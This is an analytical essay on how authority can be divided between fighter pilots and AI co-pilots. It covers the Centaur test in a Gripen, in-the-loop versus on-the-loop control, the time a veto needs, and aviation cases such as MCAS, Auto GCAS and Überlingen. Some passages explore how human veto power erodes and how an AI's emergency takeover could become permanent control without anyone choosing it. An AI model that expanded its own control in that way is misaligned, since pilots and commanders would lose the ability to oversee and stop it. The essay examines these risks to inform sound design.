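# Can a fighter pilot serve under an AI co-pilot? Authority, judgement and morale in human-machine teams

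## What it would mean for a pilot to serve under a machine

Air forces and aircraft makers are testing software that can fly a fighter jet with a pilot aboard, operate its sensors and signal the pilot when to shoot. In late May and early June 2025, over the Baltic Sea, a test pilot in a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, handed control of the jet to a program named Centaur. Centaur flew it against a second Gripen flown by a human. They fought beyond visual range, where opponents are too far apart to see each other and rely on radar and missiles. Once Centaur had moved the jet into firing position, it signalled the pilot to fire a simulated missile.

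Helsing (2025), the German company that built Centaur, announced that the software "gave fire commands to the pilot". Saab (2025), which built the aircraft, wrote on the same day that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". In ordinary speech, people have to obey a command but not a cue, so the two announcements leave it unclear who was in charge. Johan Segertoft, the head of Saab's Gripen business, said in TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft". All of these descriptions could be true at once, because being in charge of a fighter involves several jobs that human crews have long divided among themselves.

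### The people who share a fighter's work

Every crewed aircraft has a pilot in command, the person with final authority over its safe operation and responsibility for it. The American civil rule is in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, and military manuals use nearly the same words. The U.S. Air Force's *F-22A--Operations Procedures* (2018), for pilots of a single-seat stealth fighter, adds "regardless of rank", so a lieutenant has final authority over the operation of his own jet even when a colonel leads the formation. The authority comes with a duty to explain its use. Under Air Education and Training Command's *T-7 Operations Procedures* (2026), written for instructors on a new American jet trainer, a pilot in command may depart from the manual to save the aircraft in an emergency, but the crew must report the departure to squadron leaders within 24 hours.

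Fighters usually fly in formations of two or four, with one pilot as the flight lead and the others as wingmen. *The flight lead concept* (Callaghan, 2013), written when Callaghan commanded a squadron at an American training base, makes the flight lead responsible for the success of the mission and the safe return of the formation. *How to be a Great Wingman* (Vicars, 2015) lists the tasks Vicars had as an F-16 wingman in order of priority: keep the flight lead in sight, hold the directed position, shoot down what the flight lead told him to shoot down, and put his bombs on target. He could decide only how to carry out those tasks. A wingman acknowledges an order by calling out "Two!", his number in the formation, whether or not he agrees with it.

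So a fighter pilot who fires because somebody else picked the target is doing ordinary work. The new element over the Baltic was the source of the instruction. Even a wingman, though, may call "knock it off" on the radio when safety is at stake. The T-7 manual gives every member of a flight this power, and all the others must repeat the call and stop tactical manoeuvring.

Some fighters carry a weapon systems officer, who sits behind the pilot and works the sensors and weapons while the pilot flies. The newest generation of Western fighters in service has only one seat. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article by a Spanish F-18 pilot at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated research centre, noted that two-seat versions of new Chinese and Russian fighters were under test or discussion. The article described the reasons as unclear, but suggested that air operations had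 become complex enough for the next generation of fighters to benefit from a weapon systems officer.

Pilots also receive guidance from outside the cockpit. An air battle manager is an officer who follows the wider fight on radar, from a ground station or an aircraft such as the E-3, and makes decisions as it unfolds. Paulson, in *Air Battle Managers*, lists pairing shooters with targets as a core function of the job. One air battle manager she quotes compares the work to that of an offensive coordinator in American football, who changes the game plan from behind the scenes while others play.

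### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses sensor data to choose actions in flight. Its makers usually train it in simulation rather than scripting its behaviour step by step. An AI co-pilot is an AI agent aboard a crewed aircraft that shares the work of flying, operating sensors or choosing tactics with the pilot.

An ordinary autopilot carries out the pilot's choices. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, describes the type common in light aircraft. This type controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings) to hold a heading and an altitude or fly a programmed course. If the wind pushes the aircraft left of course, the autopilot steers it back to the right. A pilot who knows the settings can predict nearly everything it will do. Centaur planned its manoeuvres using continuous readings from the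 Gripen's own sensors, according to Helsing, and had no set course to follow. A pilot aboard can know that the aim is to win the engagement and still not know why the jet has just turned left.

Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. The program starts with a policy, a rule that turns each situation (say, its own speed and height and the opponent's range and bearing) into an action such as a turn or a climb. At first the choices are close to random. A simulator plays out the fight and returns a number called the reward. A designer might give plus one for hitting the opponent and minus one for taking a hit. The training software then adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the process repeats. After enough fights, the policy favours actions that tend to raise the total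 reward over a whole engagement, including some that gain nothing immediately. Helsing used self-play, a variant in which the agent fights versions of itself, so its opposition improves as it does.

When an agent is rewarded only at the end of a fight, it is hard to tell which of several hundred earlier choices led to the reward. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article describes a common remedy, reward shaping, in which designers also assign values to intermediate steps. For example, reaching an advantageous firing position might earn a fraction of the reward for a hit. The agent must also keep trying moves of unknown value, because otherwise it would settle on the first tactic that worked.

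Simulation lets the agent do all this repetition quickly. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for artificial intelligence, told reporters that the agent did around 50 pilot-years of virtual flying in a few hours for the third test flight, TWZ reported. That figure comes from the company and does not measure how closely the simulator resembled a real fight.

In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the American military research agency DARPA, an AI agent beat a human fighter pilot in every simulated dogfight. But the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article points out that the agent received the opponent's flight data directly, while the human had to follow the opponent by eye through a virtual reality system. In real combat, such data are hard to get and not always accurate. The article adds that training an agent on information that is incomplete or has been tampered with can lead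 it to make ineffective or dangerous decisions.

### Control, direction and command

A pilot might be subordinate to such software in three senses. The machine may have control, meaning it is operating the aircraft or one of its systems at that moment. It may give direction, meaning it sets the next task for whoever has control. Or it may hold command, meaning it has recognised authority to give binding orders and the duty to answer for them.

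An autopilot on a long cruise has only control of the aircraft. The pilot chose the heading and can take control back. Two people in a training jet can also pass control between them without changing who is pilot in command. Under the T-7 manual, one says "You have the aircraft", the other replies "I have the aircraft", and the second person takes over the flying.

The flight director is the everyday case of direction without control. Florida International University's *Flight Instruments* explains that it computes the steering needed to reach and hold a desired path. The pilot sees the result as bars on the main display. *Flight Director Operation*, from the avionics maker Garmin, calls the output "pitch and roll commands" and notes that the pilot can follow them by hand. Garmin's system limits these commands to 30 degrees of bank and to a pitch between 15 degrees below the horizon and 20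 degrees above. On a routine approach, a pilot may follow a machine's commands by hand for minutes at a time without anyone regarding the machine as the captain.

Part of the explanation is vocabulary. To an engineer, a command is a signal that one part of a system sends to another, with no claim to obedience, and Helsing may have meant no more than that by "fire commands". But the comparison with a flight director is limited, because a flight director guides the pilot along a path the crew has selected, while Centaur's signal to fire came from a plan the software had made itself. A pilot who acts on that signal therefore accepts a judgement about tactics as well as a steering correction.

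There is no everyday example of a machine in command, so this one uses people. When the co-pilot is flying an airliner and an air traffic controller assigns the next heading, the co-pilot has control, the controller gives direction, and the captain holds command without touching the controls. *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, a rule published by the CAA, the British regulator, makes the pilot-in-command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". It also lets that pilot depart from the rules when absolutely necessary for safety.

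Command also does not depend on being the best at the task. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) puts an American airline captain "in command of the aircraft and crew", with full authority over the other crew members even if the captain lacks the certificates to do their jobs. By the same reasoning, an AI agent does not gain command by outflying every pilot in the squadron.

Military formations also separate direction from command, and they are a closer match to the Gripen. The U.S. Navy's *Section Daytime Flight Procedures*, a draft training manual for pairs of aircraft, distinguishes the formation lead from the flight lead. The formation lead flies in front and handles the immediate conduct of the flight, such as staying clear of traffic and weather. The flight lead is an instructor who has ultimate responsibility for the flight and may be in either aircraft. In another U.S. Navy training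 document, the flight lead keeps the same callsign in both positions, so that nobody mistakes a change of position for a change of leader. The pilot in front can therefore set the next turn for a senior pilot behind, who follows it without coming under the front pilot's command and remains answerable for the whole flight.

In the Gripen, Centaur controlled the flight path. It also gave the pilot direction on when to fire, at least if the test plan called for him to act on the signal. Neither Saab nor Helsing said in its announcement whether he was free to decline. According to Saab, the pilot remained in command throughout.

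DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme started from a different split, in which the agent would fly while the human chose the engagement strategy, the targets and the weapon. The machine would have had control, and the pilot would have kept direction. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article described that plan in 2022 and called it difficult to imagine going further, with the pilot as a passenger while an AI manoeuvred into a firing position and then passed him the weapons. In 2025, Saab and Helsing flew something close to that arrangement with simulated weapons.

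### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the machine waits for approval before it acts, and on the loop when the machine acts unless the human stops it. A pilot can veto a missile launch under either arrangement, but if the pilot does nothing, the machine launches the missile only when the pilot is on the loop.

The Gripen flights used both arrangements. Centaur needed no approval for each turn, but a safety pilot, a test pilot aboard the aircraft, could take back control at any time. The human was therefore on the loop for the manoeuvres, but in the loop for the simulated shot, because the software gave the cue and left the firing to him.

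In air combat, waiting for a human may mean missing the shot. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article discusses whether a pilot should keep every weapons action for himself if his reaction time loses critical seconds. It also discusses the harder case of whether the machine should fire on its own if a tight turn makes the pilot lose consciousness. Software can keep flying through such a turn, which might be the only way to gain an advantage. While the pilot is unconscious, an agent that needs his approval cannot shoot, and he cannot stop one that is allowed to fire unless he vetoes it.

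Writers on mixed teams call a human who directs machines a centaur, after the Greek creature with a human head on a horse's body. They call a machine that directs humans a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Helsing named its agent after the centaur, but that leaves open whether a pilot who fires on the agent's cue is directing it or being directed by it.

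## How authority can be divided between pilot and AI co-pilot

The centaur and minotaur images leave out details that determine whether a pilot who fires on a machine's cue is directing the machine or working for it. Somebody or something starts each action, such as a turn, a change of radar setting or a missile shot, and somebody may be able to stop it or take the job back afterwards. Pilot and software can share these powers in six main ways, listed here from least to most machine authority.

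| Arrangement | Who starts an action | Who can stop it | Who can take the job back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The pilot | The pilot, by ignoring the advice | The pilot never gives it up |
| The machine acts after approval | The machine proposes, and the pilot's approval starts it | The pilot, by withholding approval | The pilot, until the action is irreversible |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The machine | The pilot, before a deadline | The pilot, until the action is irreversible |
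| The machine holds one function outright | The machine, within that function | Nobody, action by action | The pilot, by switching the agent off, if the design allows it |
| The machine takes over in an emergency | The machine, when it detects the danger | The pilot, if he has an override | The pilot by override, or else the machine hands back once the danger has passed |
| The machine directs the whole fight | The machine sets tasks, and the pilot or other software carries them out | The pilot, by refusing a task | The pilot or a human commander, by dismissing the agent |

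An override is a power to cancel or replace what the other party is doing. Either the pilot or the machine can have one over the other.

A Spanish F-18 pilot, writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, found the advisory arrangement the easiest to picture in a real fighter. The pilot flies, and the AI supplies threat diagnoses, warnings and possible defensive manoeuvres. A pilot who must approve the AI's actions before it takes them is "in the loop", while one who can veto them is "on the loop". Vetoing is more demanding, because he has to notice the action, judge it and respond before a deadline. He can cancel a turn halfway through, but neither power helps after an irreversible step such as a missile launch.

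An AI agent can have full control of one function while the pilot controls everything else. In a 2020 test, for example, the agent ARTUµ controlled the radar of an American U-2 spy plane. The pilot may still lose influence over the rest of the flight, because the radar gives him no information about parts of the sky where the agent hasn't pointed it.

Emergency takeover gives the machine wide authority for a short time, so the trigger matters a great deal. Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter away from the ground when a crash is imminent, has a narrow trigger. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article raises a broader possibility, in which the AI only advises until it recognises a critical risk and calculates that it can respond faster or better than the human. The article leaves open whether the pilot should have to authorise that switch. If not, the software would judge its own competence,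 and in a close fight it might calculate that it is faster almost all the time. Emergency takeover could then become permanent control without anyone having chosen it.

The widest arrangement, direction of the whole fight, involves more than one jet. AI might control only some of the jets in a formation, and some of the pilots might be unconscious. The same article raises the questions of whether control of the entire formation should then go to the AI or to any pilot who is still awake, and whether an AI-flown jet would talk to the other crews by datalink, voice or both. A pilot who receives a task from such an agent needs to know whether it is acting for his own jet or for the whole formation.

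### Rating each part of the work separately

The same agent may have high authority over one part of the job and low authority over another, which a single scale of machine authority does not show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer rates the automation of each function separately, from low to high.

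For decisions, they used a ten-level scale developed from work Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then must inform the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

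An engagement beyond visual range passes through all four functions. Suppose a fighter's radar picks up an unknown aircraft at long distance.

- **Gathering:** With little automation, the pilot points the radar and sorts the returns himself. With a lot, software steers the radar, merges its picture with data from other aircraft and filters what reaches the display.
- **Analysing:** The pilot needs to know who the other aircraft is, whether his missile could reach it and whether its missile could reach him. He can estimate this from range, height and speed, or software can calculate it.
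- **Deciding:** Somebody has to choose a target, a moment to shoot and a moment to turn away.
- **Acting:** Somebody has to fly the turn and release the missile.

On this scheme, Centaur's manoeuvres over the Baltic were above level 6. It also cued the pilot to fire, which was level 4 for the decision and manual for the action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a critique of how people talk about military AI, repeats reports that the software was "acting fully autonomously" in this test, but that was true only of the flying.

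Although the functions are rated separately, software that only analyses can settle a decision that the ratings assign to the human. *PoKER* (2026) presents a machine-learning model for the analysis stage, which estimates the probability that an air-to-air missile will kill its target. If a display built on such a model gave one target an 80 percent chance and another 30 percent, the pilot would be free to choose either but would almost always choose the first. The pilot also has little means of checking the number. Outside researchers can do only slightly better, because *PoKER* relies on classified data and its results cannot be fully reproduced.

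Parasuraman and colleagues meant the ratings as a starting point for design. In their account, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer choosing a level should first ask how it will affect the human's workload, awareness of the situation and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. An agent that is excellent at choosing when to shoot might still fail the first of these tests if its pilot no longer knows why the moment is right.

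The AI's level of authority can also change during a mission. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) models a planning cell in which a human and an AI agent jointly weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. In the model, the machine's authority rises with trust (weighted 0.45) and shared awareness of the situation (0.35), and falls when uncertainty jumps (0.25). During the first 30 minutes of the simulated session, authority rose gradually and the human's mental workload stayed below overload. When authority later fell, the calculated military advantage dropped below zero, because the model calculates advantage partly from the machine's authority.

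The run had no human participants, so it shows only what follows from those equations. Still, many designers would find the policy natural, but in a cockpit it would hand work back to the pilot when he had the least time for it, because uncertainty jumps when an unexpected missile appears or a sensor fails.

### Crews whose mission commander is not the pilot

Human crews have used the widest arrangement for decades, with a person in the AI's role. On the U.S. Navy's E-2 Hawkeye radar aircraft and P-8 submarine hunters, the mission commander may be a naval flight officer, who sits behind the cockpit and specializes in sensors, weapons and tactics but is not qualified to fly the aircraft.

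The Navy's general flight manual, CNAF M-3710.7, makes the mission commander responsible for directing the plan and for all phases of the assigned mission, whether it involves one aircraft or a formation. The exception is flight safety where it concerns physical control of the aircraft, which is the responsibility of the pilot in command. On a submarine hunt, for example, the mission commander can order the aircraft down for a closer look at something on the surface. The pilot can refuse because the cloud is too low or an engine is running badly, but not because he would rather search somewhere else.

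It seems an AI could do much of the mission commander's job. The job doesn't require handling the controls, and its daily work is gathering and analysing information and making decisions, which AI agents already do in simulated air combat. Under this arrangement, the pilot would be subordinate to the AI on tactics but would keep a protected area of authority.

But the manual gives the post of mission commander to a qualified officer designated by a proper authority, and that officer answers for the result. A 2025 NASA technical memorandum on automated systems that keep aircraft apart in civil airspace allows authority and responsibility to pass to a fully automated system, but holds that accountability "must ultimately reside with humans", individually or as an organisation. On that view, an AI could do the mission commander's work while a person elsewhere held the post. The law of command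 would determine whether the AI's instructions were then binding on the pilot.

The boundary is also harder to apply in a fighter than in a patrol aircraft. Turning a fighter into firing position is a tactical choice, but the same turn may make the pilot black out or burn the fuel he needs to get home. Physical control and tactics overlap for most of the engagement, so a pilot who used his safety authority strictly could refuse a large share of the agent's orders.

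How an AI co-pilot responds to a refusal matters as much as the pilot's right to refuse. A human mission commander who hears "unable, low on fuel" makes a new plan. An AI would have to register both the refusal and the reason for it, or it might keep issuing the same order.

### How much time a veto needs

A pilot's power to stop the machine is useful only if he has time to use it. The time available is the distance to the threat divided by its closing speed. Suppose a missile is 10 km away, and the AI co-pilot proposes an evasive turn that it will fly unless the pilot objects. If the missile is closing at 1,000 metres per second, it will arrive in 10 seconds.

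Suppose the pilot takes 2 seconds to notice the proposal, 6 to assess it and 1 to press a button. All these values are illustrative. The veto takes 9 seconds in total, which leaves 1 second to spare. If the missile is 5 km away when the proposal appears, he has only 5 seconds, which is 4 too few. At this closing speed, the missile must be at least 9 km away for him to veto in time.

Even that is generous, because the jet must start turning before the missile arrives. If it needs the last 3 seconds to get out of the way, the turn must begin at the seventh second. For the pilot to finish his 9 seconds of work before the turn, the missile must be at least 12 km away when he starts. A real missile also slows down once its motor burns out, and a target that turns away lowers the closing speed, so the distance needed changes throughout the encounter.

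Assessment takes up most of the time a veto needs, so a hurried pilot can save time by shortening it. If he cuts it from 6 seconds to 2, the veto fits inside 5 seconds, but only because he hardly checks the proposal. The machine has then made the decision in practice, even though he still formally has a veto.

When time is short, whether the agent should need the pilot's approval or act unless he vetoes it depends on the action. If the agent needs approval for an evasive turn and the pilot responds late, the missile hits. If it can turn unless vetoed, the aircraft escapes even when he doesn't respond. Approval is the safer rule for firing at another aircraft, because a late approval may lose the opportunity, but a late veto means the jet has launched a missile without any human having judged the target. A designer could reasonably let the same agent dodge without permission and require permission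 to fire.

There is still pressure to require fewer human permissions. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that as AI speeds up combat, people may begin to see the human as a "temporal bottleneck" and try to reduce his input. That temptation has some force because the opponent's software might not spend the time a human needs to assess a situation.

#### Measured takeover times

Most measurements of how fast people take over from automation come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take control. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a push of the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel.

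Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the study means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They caution that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators.

The car figures are better evidence for the noticing and acting parts of the budget than for the 6 seconds of assessment. A first movement of the wheel at 2.72 seconds shows that a driver has begun to steer, but not that he has compared the machine's plan with a better one. A driver can also look up and see the road, while a pilot fighting beyond visual range must judge an opponent he sees only as symbols on a display. The 2.72 seconds therefore does not by itself show that the illustrative 9 seconds is pessimistic or that a veto at 5 km would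 be easy.

The spread of takeover times matters more than the average, because typically most people respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. Suppose nine drivers need 2 seconds each and a tenth needs 12. The average is 3 seconds, but a car that allows only 3 seconds leaves the tenth driver 9 seconds short. Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that affect takeover time, including fatigue, workload and what the driver was doing before the request. Demanding side tasks tend to slow people down, and a fighter pilot will usually have one while the agent is flying, because freeing him for other work is a main reason to let the agent fly.

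Drivers given very little time to take over do so quickly but badly, and overreact. More time improves the takeover up to a point, after which drivers respond more slowly and may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation, then add a margin. A car can often slow down to provide that time, but the designer of a fighter's software cannot slow the missile, and can only warn earlier or decide in advance what the agent may do when the pilot is predicted to need more time than is left.

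*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise* describes a test by Casner and colleagues in which eighteen pilots faced a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the correct procedures less well when the events came as a surprise. A pilot who expects a veto prompt will therefore probably respond faster than one who meets it unexpectedly in a real fight.

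Even with enough time to intervene, a supervisor has to decide when to do it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of the future system and took them through situations it might produce. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong and disrupts a plan that might have worked, while one who waits for clear evidence has little time left to solve the problem. A pilot with a veto over an AI co-pilot has less time to make the same choice, and the AI's unfamiliar tactics make it harder because a brilliant manoeuvre and a mistaken one may look alike for the first few seconds.

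### How handover fails

The simplest failure is confusion about who is doing what. Two people in a training jet prevent it by saying aloud who has the aircraft and waiting for the reply. Software can change state without any such exchange. Suppose an agent can be set either to wait for approval or to act unless vetoed, and the pilot misremembers it as waiting for approval. He wants more time to look at a proposed shot, so he does nothing, and the agent launches the missile.

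Automation often returns control when it reaches the limit of what it can manage. This late handback gives the pilot the aircraft when it is in its worst position and he knows least about how it got there. An AI agent that has been fighting for two minutes may hand over a jet that is slow, low on fuel and badly placed, and the pilot then has to finish a plan he did not make.

The pilot and the AI co-pilot may also act at the same time. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. They could stop or reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again 5 seconds later. MCAS was a simple automatic function that did not learn as an AI agent does, and it was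 used on airliners rather than in combat, but the same kind of conflict over control could occur in any shared cockpit.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the aircraft automatically pushed its nose down more than 20 times in about the last 6 minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly. All 189 people aboard died. The pilots had a working override throughout, but each use of it held off the next movement for only a few seconds.

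Flight data from Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March indicate that the crew did cut off power to the tail's motor. Taking back control this way stopped MCAS from moving the tail, but the aircraft stayed in the nose-down condition MCAS had already created, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The data suggest that they later restored the power. Another automatic movement followed, the nose dropped, and all 157 people aboard died.

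The 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 is evidence that the pilot should not always prevail over the machine. The aircraft had stalled, meaning that its wings had lost lift because they met the air too steeply, and recovery required lowering the nose. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, the crew instead pulled back and overrode the automatic safety system. The machine was right in that case, whereas in the MAX accidents it acted on a false reading and the pilots were right to resist it, so a fixed rule about who prevails would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

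Before the accidents, Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS in a simulator by moving the simulated tail as MCAS would. It assumed from official guidance that a pilot would recognise the fault and correct it immediately, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause it. On the accident flights, that failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. A team measuring how quickly pilots can veto an AI co-pilot would make the same mistake if it tested the veto without the missile warnings, radio calls and failing sensors likely to accompany it.

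On the Lion Air jet's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault. After the tail had moved automatically several times, the captain cut the power to its motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for good. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

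## Automated systems that already overrule or direct pilots

Machines have overruled or directed pilots for decades, though only in a few situations. Software on American F-16s takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. Airline crews must follow a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller gives them the opposite instruction. During the Cold War, computers on the ground steered interceptors towards their targets by radio. None of these systems needs AI. They follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, so a pilot can in principle learn when they will act and what they will do.

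### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up or have passed out in a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

The Air Force first tried ground-collision warnings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these often came too early, and pilots who found them annoying ignored them or switched them off. Warnings also could not save an unconscious pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The Air Force and NASA therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which can recover the aircraft without the pilot's input.

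Auto GCAS compares the jet's GPS position with a stored terrain map. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and adds a safety margin. Only when that path would barely clear the ground does the software take the controls. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, with the wings producing five times the lift of level flight, then returns control to the pilot.

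A simplified example shows how much height a recovery needs. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. Levelling the wings takes 1 second, during which the jet loses 125 metres of height. It then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of this, and the remaining 4 g bends the path into a curve with a radius of v² ÷ 4g, or about 1,600 metres. The jet loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 215 metres, before it is level. The recovery must therefore begin at least 340 metres above the ground. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, it needs only 28 metres.

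A warning set to a fixed height of 340 metres would come just in time in the steep dive but would sound constantly during ordinary low flying. The designers of Auto GCAS measured the margin in seconds instead. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

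An automatic recovery has to begin after the pilot's own limit, to avoid being a nuisance, but before the last moment at which it can still work. The designers called the time between these two points the nuisance budget. If pilots in the 30-degree dive typically waited until 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the software would have 1.5 seconds, or about 190 metres of height, to act.

An unnecessary pull-up, or nuisance activation, can ruin an attack or, in formation, send the jet towards another aircraft. NASA slides from 2009 list the design aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Under the first rule, the software should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, so the pilot keeps control in doubtful cases.

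The test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the final flight crossed the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check whether the jet could fly low without unwarranted pull-ups. Researchers are still working to prevent these pull-ups, and Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that earlier studies paid the problem too little attention.

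The pilot can usually see a recovery coming because two arrowheads on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of him, move towards each other as the jet nears the trigger point. He can also override the system or turn it off, according to the trade site Defence Blog. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35A's system first prompts the pilot to act and takes control only if he does not respond. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes a companion function that lets a pilot start an automatic recovery himself. A pilot who knows he is disoriented can therefore hand over control of the aircraft.

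The laboratory's latest count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, up from 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in an earlier AFRL article. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no newer total. One of the pilots saved was an allied F-16 pilot who lost consciousness on a training flight. The system rolled the jet upright and recovered it without him, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he later met the team that had tested the system. His case is clear, but a save is harder to establish when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

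Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had been trained to fly. Test pilots know a system far better than most squadron pilots do, so the interviews may not show how quickly squadron pilots come to trust it. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save him might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how low he can go.

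### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which directs pilots but does not take control. It tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for it but does not permit them to manoeuvre. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot should disconnect the autopilot and begin the climb within 5 seconds. In the previous section's illustrative veto, assessment alone needed more time than that.

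If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If one crew stays level instead, the other aircraft's manoeuvre still creates some separation, but a crew that does the opposite of its instruction cancels that manoeuvre.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual part of his conflict alarm and, until the last minute, his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach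 him.

TCAS issued traffic advisories in both cockpits 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they started down. At almost the same moment, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A co-pilot sitting behind the Tupolev's two pilots, with no official duty on the flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

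The controller then repeated his instruction and mistakenly said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left. He did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received. The Boeing's pilots reported their TCAS descent 23 seconds after it began, but other radio traffic obscured the message. Both aircraft descended, the Boeing on TCAS instructions and the Tupolev on the controller's, and they collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

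The Tupolev crew had chosen between the controller and TCAS without a clear rule on which came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but had put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to exercise their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument.

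ICAO had already given clearer guidance. Its 2002 letter to member states pointed out that its 1997 training objectives advised pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller. But DW reported that, after the accident, Russian officials insisted their crews should consider both and decide for themselves. Albright's account for pilots, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), calls it unfair to put the blame squarely on the Russian crew. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided in very similar circumstances.

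The BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that in a TCAS conflict he has no better basis for deciding than TCAS. The crews at Überlingen were approaching each other in darkness at about 700 knots (1,300 km/h), too fast to avoid a collision by eye. The Tupolev crew also could not judge its own manoeuvre in isolation, because whether the manoeuvre was safe depended on the instruction TCAS had just given the Boeing crew.

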